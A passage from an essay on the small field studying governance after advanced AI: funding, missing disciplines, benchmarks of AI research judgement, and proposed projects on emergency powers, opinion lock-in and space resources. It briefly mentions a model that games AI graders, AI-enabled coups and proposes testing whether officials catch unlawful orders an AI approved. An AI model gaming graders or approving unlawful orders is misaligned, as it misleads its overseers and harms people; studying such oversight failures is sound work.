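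Even the figure of 400 to 500 can be misleading. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile*, the version of the 80,000 Hours article posted for discussion in 2022, had worked on space policy at a think tank and was surprised to find that only a handful of organisations were seriously engaged in it, and that very few of them had the connections to influence policy.

### Who is missing

Judging by the July workshop's speaker list, some disciplines are nearly absent from this work. Most of the thirteen speakers came from AI research, AI policy or small non-profits. The list identifies one political scientist and one legal scholar. None of the speakers was a historian, although Duvenaud named historical parallels first among the day's themes. The December programme had more philosophers, a psychologist and perhaps an economist. Neither list included a constitutional lawyer or a space lawyer,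 although both professions are large.

Qiu was the only July speaker from a Chinese institution, though many proposals in this literature need China's agreement. Anthropologists are also missing, as are soldiers, who know best when troops refuse an order.

This is partly because the field recruits largely through AI research and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. A historian of the Venetian Republic, for example, is unlikely to come across the field and might doubt that a forum post was worth answering.

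### How easily the field could shrink

Forethought raised $5.2 million in the year before its appeal, which is comfortable for 15 people, but much of the field now depends on that funding. Its donors are private individuals and institutions. Two grant-making organisations, Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), have evaluated Forethought and recommended it to donors in their networks. If both withdrew their recommendations, many of those donors might stop giving.

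Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who made a grant to Forethought, wrote under the appeal that he had not engaged much with the organisation's work and had relied partly on the good opinion of people he respects. That is a normal way to make grants, but it means that several endorsements may rest on the judgement of the same few people.

The endorsements overlap in other ways. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, Moorhouse wrote its article on space, and Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' latest ranking of problems. A sceptical commenter asked Forethought what independently verifiable outcome would show that its research works, and what finding would make it abandon a major part of its agenda. The commenter argued that podcast audiences and influence within the same community don't show that any risk has fallen. These questions are fair because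 Forethought wants to change what governments and AI companies do.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was the field's first real home. Armstrong and Sandberg worked there when they wrote *Eternity in six hours*, and Moorhouse was there when he wrote about space for 80,000 Hours. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed it in April 2024, although it had not lost its donors. Sandberg has since moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls Forethought "basically a spiritual successor" to the old institute, but Forethought has no university behind it and so has no permanent posts to offer.

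People also leave because something else seems more urgent, and a field with the equivalent of three full-time researchers can lose a third of its capacity when one of them goes. Joe Carlsmith, who gave the longest talk at the July workshop, has moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Moorhouse wrote in 2022 that he was "significantly less excited" about long-term space governance than about alignment and AI governance.

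New funding may come from AI companies' staff. Nanda mentioned possible donations from Anthropic employees, and the company brought that closer when it went public in November 2026. Some research on who should control AI companies would then depend on donors whose wealth consists of shares in such a company.

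## Which of these questions can be studied productively now, and by whom?

A few dozen people can't properly study machine-run states, permanent regimes and the ownership of stars all at once, so they have to choose. The size of a question is a poor guide, because the largest ones in this literature are often those on which anyone can do least. It is more useful to ask four things about a proposed project:

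1. Timing: must somebody make the decision before better AI advice is available?
2. Evidence: is there data or a precedent to learn from?
3. Robustness: would the answer survive large changes in forecasts, such as AGI arriving in 2060 instead of 2030?
4. Use: is there a person or body that could act on the answer?

Timing matters most when the work has to compete with alignment research for people. If there is a 20% chance that a decision will come before good AI advice, studying it today is worth at most about a fifth of what it would be worth if the decision were certain to come first. The exception is work that would also improve the later advice. A project that fails the evidence test will mostly produce opinions, and one that fails the use test will produce a paper nobody needs. Failing two tests is usually a good reason to choose a different project, though failing one may be tolerable.

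### The case for waiting

Some projects are better left to a team of aligned superintelligent systems, which could read every constitution ever written, simulate thousands of variations and do a scholar's life's work in an afternoon. Anything people wrote on the subject beforehand would look outdated, and they could have spent those years making sure that the systems were aligned.

In a section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss when people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence. They accept that it could solve some problems, but argue that others will arrive before it does, and that some have solutions people must start on earlier. Early decisions set precedents, some remedies take a long time to work, and people are still behind a "veil of ignorance" because nobody knows who will come out ahead. Their examples in the newsletter summary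 are agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow-moving institutions.

The veil of ignorance is the best reason given for studying these questions now. A superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent power-sharing treaty, but it couldn't easily persuade a government that had already won to sign it. Time lags are nearly as convincing a reason, because no adviser can go back and collect data that nobody collected. Precedents are a weaker reason because powerful states ignore precedents when it suits them, as the United States did in 2025 when it bypassed the international regime for seabed mining.

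MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people can make superintelligent help arrive sooner, improve it and change who has access to it. Those who plan to wait for that help therefore still have some work to do. For example, if the president has a superintelligent adviser and parliament doesn't, leaving constitutional questions to AI lets the president decide them.

### Can AI judge research yet?

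AI is already extremely good at questions whose answers can be checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped to solve problems that had been open for years. AI now proves major theorems, and a computer can check such proofs line by line. Nobody can check a constitution that way, so anyone who defers to AI on questions of that kind has to trust its judgement.

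Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a kind of judgement closer to what deferral needs. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, then asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models did no better than guessing.

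Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. But the test has only 92 pairs, and guessing on that many will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's lead over the others may be partly luck.

The human lead is also less impressive than it looks. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues added the discussions and dropped the less confident judgements. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed them. Another reader calculated that each human judge had spent about ten minutes per proposal.

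Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals moved the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it must have done far worse than chance on the other 18.

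AI has already overtaken experts at some kinds of research judgement where the results can be scored. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how well they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human score with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, but public benchmarks for each failure already existed.

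Human judgment of research ideas is also a doubtful standard. In a contest described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), experts predicted which idea in each of 45 pairs had worked better. A majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, while a specially trained AI system was right 64.4% of the time.

Training may also improve AI's judgement in softer subjects. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports on small models trained on scientists' own ratings of research ideas. In social science, the trained model picked the idea that a scientist had rated higher in 64% of comparisons for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Across fields, these models agreed with scientists more often than scientists agreed with each other. This suggests that models partly lack examples of good judgement, which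 people can supply, although a model that agrees with social scientists may still be wrong about society.

Other recent assessments of AI are less positive. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. Mowshowitz adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which would be alarming in a model that advises on constitutions.

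The case for waiting is already strong for work that someone can score, such as running simulations or checking a model's algebra, but weaker for choosing which question to ask or deciding what counts as a good answer. That could change quickly. On Sherburn's main measure, the best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though on a simpler measure it doubles only every 14.6 months. This favors projects that produce results in one or two years over those that need ten.

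### Three projects on constitutions

Emergency powers are the part of a constitution that most often involves soldiers. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, whose constitution obliges the president to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly asks. Within three hours, 190 of the 300 members had got past soldiers and police into the building and voted to end it. The clause worked partly because the soldiers did not use the force needed to keep the members out, but robots with different orders might have.

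A team of constitutional lawyers and political scientists could go through about 100 emergencies in this way, recording who was supposed to end each one, who did, and whose refusal to obey was decisive. The project passes all four tests. Armies are buying autonomous weapons now, the records exist, the findings would be useful even if AGI were decades away, and legislators need to know which clauses implicitly depend on human soldiers. The project would fail if two people reading the same records usually disagreed about whose refusal was decisive.

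Another worthwhile project is to measure how often officials who check AI systems recognise unlawful orders. *Here Are The Pathways* cites evidence that people "in the loop" tend to defer to the machine. Staff who spot-check 2% of an AI auditor's work have an 87% chance of finding at least one of 100 concealed unlawful orders, but only if they recognise every one they see. The chance falls to 63% if they recognise half, and to 33% if they recognise a fifth. Psychologists and military lawyers could run the study by planting unlawful orders among several hundred lawful ones and telling only some of the officials that an AI system had approved the orders.

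Drafting a complete constitution for people and AI citizens is much less promising. The right text depends on whether AI systems ever become persons, whether they copy themselves and whether people can still govern without them. Nobody could adopt such a constitution now, either.

### Three projects on lock-in

The experiments on whether chatbots change people's values followed participants for two weeks at most. A year-long trial would tell AI companies and regulators much more, and it is urgent because researchers will soon be unable to measure people's opinions from before they relied heavily on AI. More than a billion people already use AI, so few volunteers would give it up for a year. Psychologists could instead randomly assign people to chatbots with different instructions, such as one that presents several moral views and another that simply answers.

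The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people.

A change in the average doesn't show that opinions have converged, since everyone could move the same way and stay just as far apart. A trial would need about 3,000 people in each group to detect a 5% fall in the spread of opinion. If a third dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,000 in all, and paying each $100 would cost about $900,000. A well-run trial that found no convergence would still be valuable, because it would weaken the case for worrying about gradual lock-in.

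Testing whether an AI system keeps interpreting a constitution the same way is a good project to divide between people and AI. Constitutional lawyers could write 50 hard cases with agreed answers, including cases where they agree that the law is unclear. AI researchers, human or artificial, could then test each new version of a model on the same cases. Results for today's models will soon be out of date, but researchers can keep using the cases.

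By contrast, estimating the odds that an AI-run regime would last a million years isn't worth much of anyone's time, because no observation in the next few decades could show whether 10% or 50% was closer to the truth.

### Three projects on space

Text for the UN working group on lunar mining and a scheme for dividing galaxies are near opposite ends of the scale, and both are worth working through in detail. Modelling the growth of space industry falls between them. Forethought says that the people who would have to negotiate limits on space expansion don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Another forecast will not change their minds, but a model that identified signs to watch for might.

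How much of a space factory's mass must come from Earth is a good question to study now. Suppose rockets can deliver 15,000 tonnes of parts a year. If 1% of each new factory must come from Earth, industry in space can add at most 1.5 million tonnes a year, however capable its robots are. If the share falls to 0.01%, the limit rises to 150 million tonnes. Engineers and economists could publish such thresholds for space agencies and defence ministries, which could then check them against real machines. The model used to calculate the thresholds would fail if reasonable changes to its other inputs moved them by a factor of a thousand.

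| Project | Discipline | First output | Likely user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare emergency-power clauses | Constitutional law, political science | A record of about 100 emergencies and whose refusal mattered | Legislators writing rules for military AI | Start now |
| Test whether officials catch unlawful orders that AI has approved | Psychology, military law | A trial with planted orders | Defence ministries, parliamentary committees | Start now |
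| Draft a constitution for people and AI citizens | Political philosophy | A model text | Nobody yet | Wait |
| Measure opinion change among AI users | Psychology, political science | A year-long randomised trial | AI companies, regulators | Start now, before the baseline disappears |
| Test whether AI keeps interpreting a constitution in the same way | Constitutional law, computer science | 50 hard cases with agreed answers | AI developers, governments buying AI | Write the cases now and let AI run the tests |
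| Estimate the odds of a million-year regime | History, forecasting | A range of probabilities | A few grant-makers | Wait |
| Draft text for the UN working group | Space law, mining engineering | One clause with a dozen test cases | National delegations | Start at once |
| Model growth from space industry | Engineering, economics | An open model with warning thresholds | Space agencies, defence ministries | Start small |
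| Divide the galaxies | Philosophy, economics | A ranking of rules under ten forecasts | Nobody yet | Two months at most, then wait |

Most of the projects worth starting need lawyers, psychologists and political scientists, who are scarce in this field but plentiful outside it.

### A clause for the UN working group

The working group hopes to reach consensus in 2027, so advice that arrives in 2030 will be too late. The rules for the seabed and for satellite orbits provide precedents. Delegations can propose text, and observer organisations have already sent suggestions.

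Forethought recommends pushing for norms on small uses of space resources that would still work for very large ones. This is harder than it sounds, because a rule that restrains small projects may not restrain large ones. Suppose states had to be consulted before anyone took more than a tenth of a celestial body. A company mining an asteroid 50 metres across would have to consult them after about 13,000 tonnes, while a company dismantling Mercury could take more than ten times the mass of the entire asteroid belt first.

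A fixed limit of a million tonnes per body has the opposite fault. The Mercury project would reach it early, but a company could use up a thousand small asteroids, totalling 130 million tonnes, without reaching it on any of them. The drafters should therefore add up everything that an operator and its sister companies take, wherever they take it. That total still would not protect scarce deposits. A lunar crater with 12,000 tonnes of ice would be empty long before anyone had mined a million tonnes, so the clause also needs a share limit. A tenth of that ice is 1,200 tonnes, which a company extracting 100 tonnes a month would take in a year.

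The better clause would require consultation when an operator is about to exceed a tenth of a body or deposit, or a million tonnes in total. Because it depends on mass rather than a date, it would still work if forecasts changed greatly. A self-copying factory that began at 500 tonnes would pass a million tonnes after about 11 doublings, and would need about 42 more to process 1% of Mercury. Governments would therefore have four decades to respond if it doubled every year, or three and a half years if it doubled every month. If nobody ever builds such a factory, the million-tonne limit will impose almost no burden. The clause's obvious weakness is that a state could consult its rivals and then carry on.

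Two space lawyers and a mining engineer could write the clause in a couple of months, using a dozen imaginary missions as test cases. They should then send it to lawyers in the United States, China, Luxembourg and several countries without a space programme. The drafting would have failed if these readers disagreed about whether the clause applied in more than two or three of the cases. Even if the drafting succeeded, the project would have failed if no delegation had proposed or even cited the clause by the time the group finished. It would be worse still if one government used the clause as an excuse to block everything else.

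### Dividing the galaxies

The best argument for dividing galaxies now is again the veil of ignorance, since governments that don't know who will launch the first probes might accept equal shares, and a government about to launch probably wouldn't. But a short treaty clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement would keep equal shares possible without dividing anything yet. Anyone who can build a probe that crosses millions of light years and starts an industry on arrival will also almost certainly have better AI advisers than anyone has today, which is a reason to postpone the division.

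Evidence on these questions is scarce. Historians can describe how Spain and Portugal divided lands they had not mapped, and economists can run bargaining games with students, but we can't learn much from either about what digital beings will want from a galaxy.

The answer also depends on forecasts. Depending on how fast probes can fly, there could be one reachable galaxy for every two people alive or only one for every 69. A rule that gives everyone an equal fraction works in either case, but how much it gives humans depends on who else counts as a person. If eight trillion digital citizens had equal claims, humanity's share would fall from 100% to about 0.1%. People who support equal shares today may be assuming that only humans would have claims.

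A philosopher and an economist could test the project in two months. They would rank the main rules, such as seizure, auctions, equal shares and common ownership, under ten forecasts that differ in who counts, what people value and how easily a star's owner can defend it. If the top-ranked rule kept changing, the project would have failed and they should stop. If one rule stayed at or near the top almost every time, the sceptical verdict in the table would be wrong and the subject would deserve more work. The first result seems much more likely, but the test is still worth the time.

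### Objections

Some critics think all this is too speculative to check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill responds with the example of early research on misaligned AI. He found the 2012 and 2013 seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* frustrating at the time, but he now thinks that early foundational work had a lot of impact. This is one success chosen in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of failed speculative fields to compare it with.

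A better answer to the critics is that a project about the distant future can still produce something people can check within a year, as the UN clause and the trial with planted orders would. The critics are right about projects that can't. Forethought itself warns that many of the actions it suggests may prove misguided or even harmful. Funders could reasonably ask every applicant to state before starting what result would count as failure.

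Whether the work takes talent from alignment depends on the person. A space lawyer who turns down the UN project will probably go back to licensing satellites. Even the projects that need computer scientists are partly useful for alignment, since developers also want to know whether a model's interpretation of its instructions drifts. The objection applies more to philosophers and other generalists who could work on either, and to donors, because the $900,000 for an opinion trial could instead pay several alignment researchers. Someone who thinks AI takeover is more likely than not should usually fund the researchers. But *Here Are The Pathways* rates loss of control to misaligned AI as one of the less neglected routes to lock-in, and AI-enabled coups as highly neglected, with little empirical work so far. An additional person will probably contribute more in an area where fewer people already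 work.

The danger of helping the wrong people is harder to dismiss. A study of emergency powers would also show which clauses are easiest to abuse, and the trial with planted orders would show which kinds of unlawful order get through. But a president planning a coup can have lawyers and generals work this out in private. Those who would resist need the information to be public, because soldiers and officials are more likely to refuse together if everyone can see that the president has broken the rules. Publishing general findings about safeguards therefore probably helps people resisting a coup more than people planning one.

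This doesn't apply to every detail. The researchers could publish how often officials missed an unlawful order, and share the missed orders only with ministries and committees that can fix the problem. In research on AI judgement, Baig and colleagues already share their benchmark only with AI safety researchers who ask for it. Even so, a critic in the forum discussion complained that Anthropic could use such a benchmark to improve its models' research judgement in general, which would speed up AI development as well as safety work. Space researchers face the same choice about what to publish, as with JordanStone's unpublished model of dismantling Mercury. Diplomats need to know at what point a space factory could outgrow its supply line, but they don't need the factory's design.
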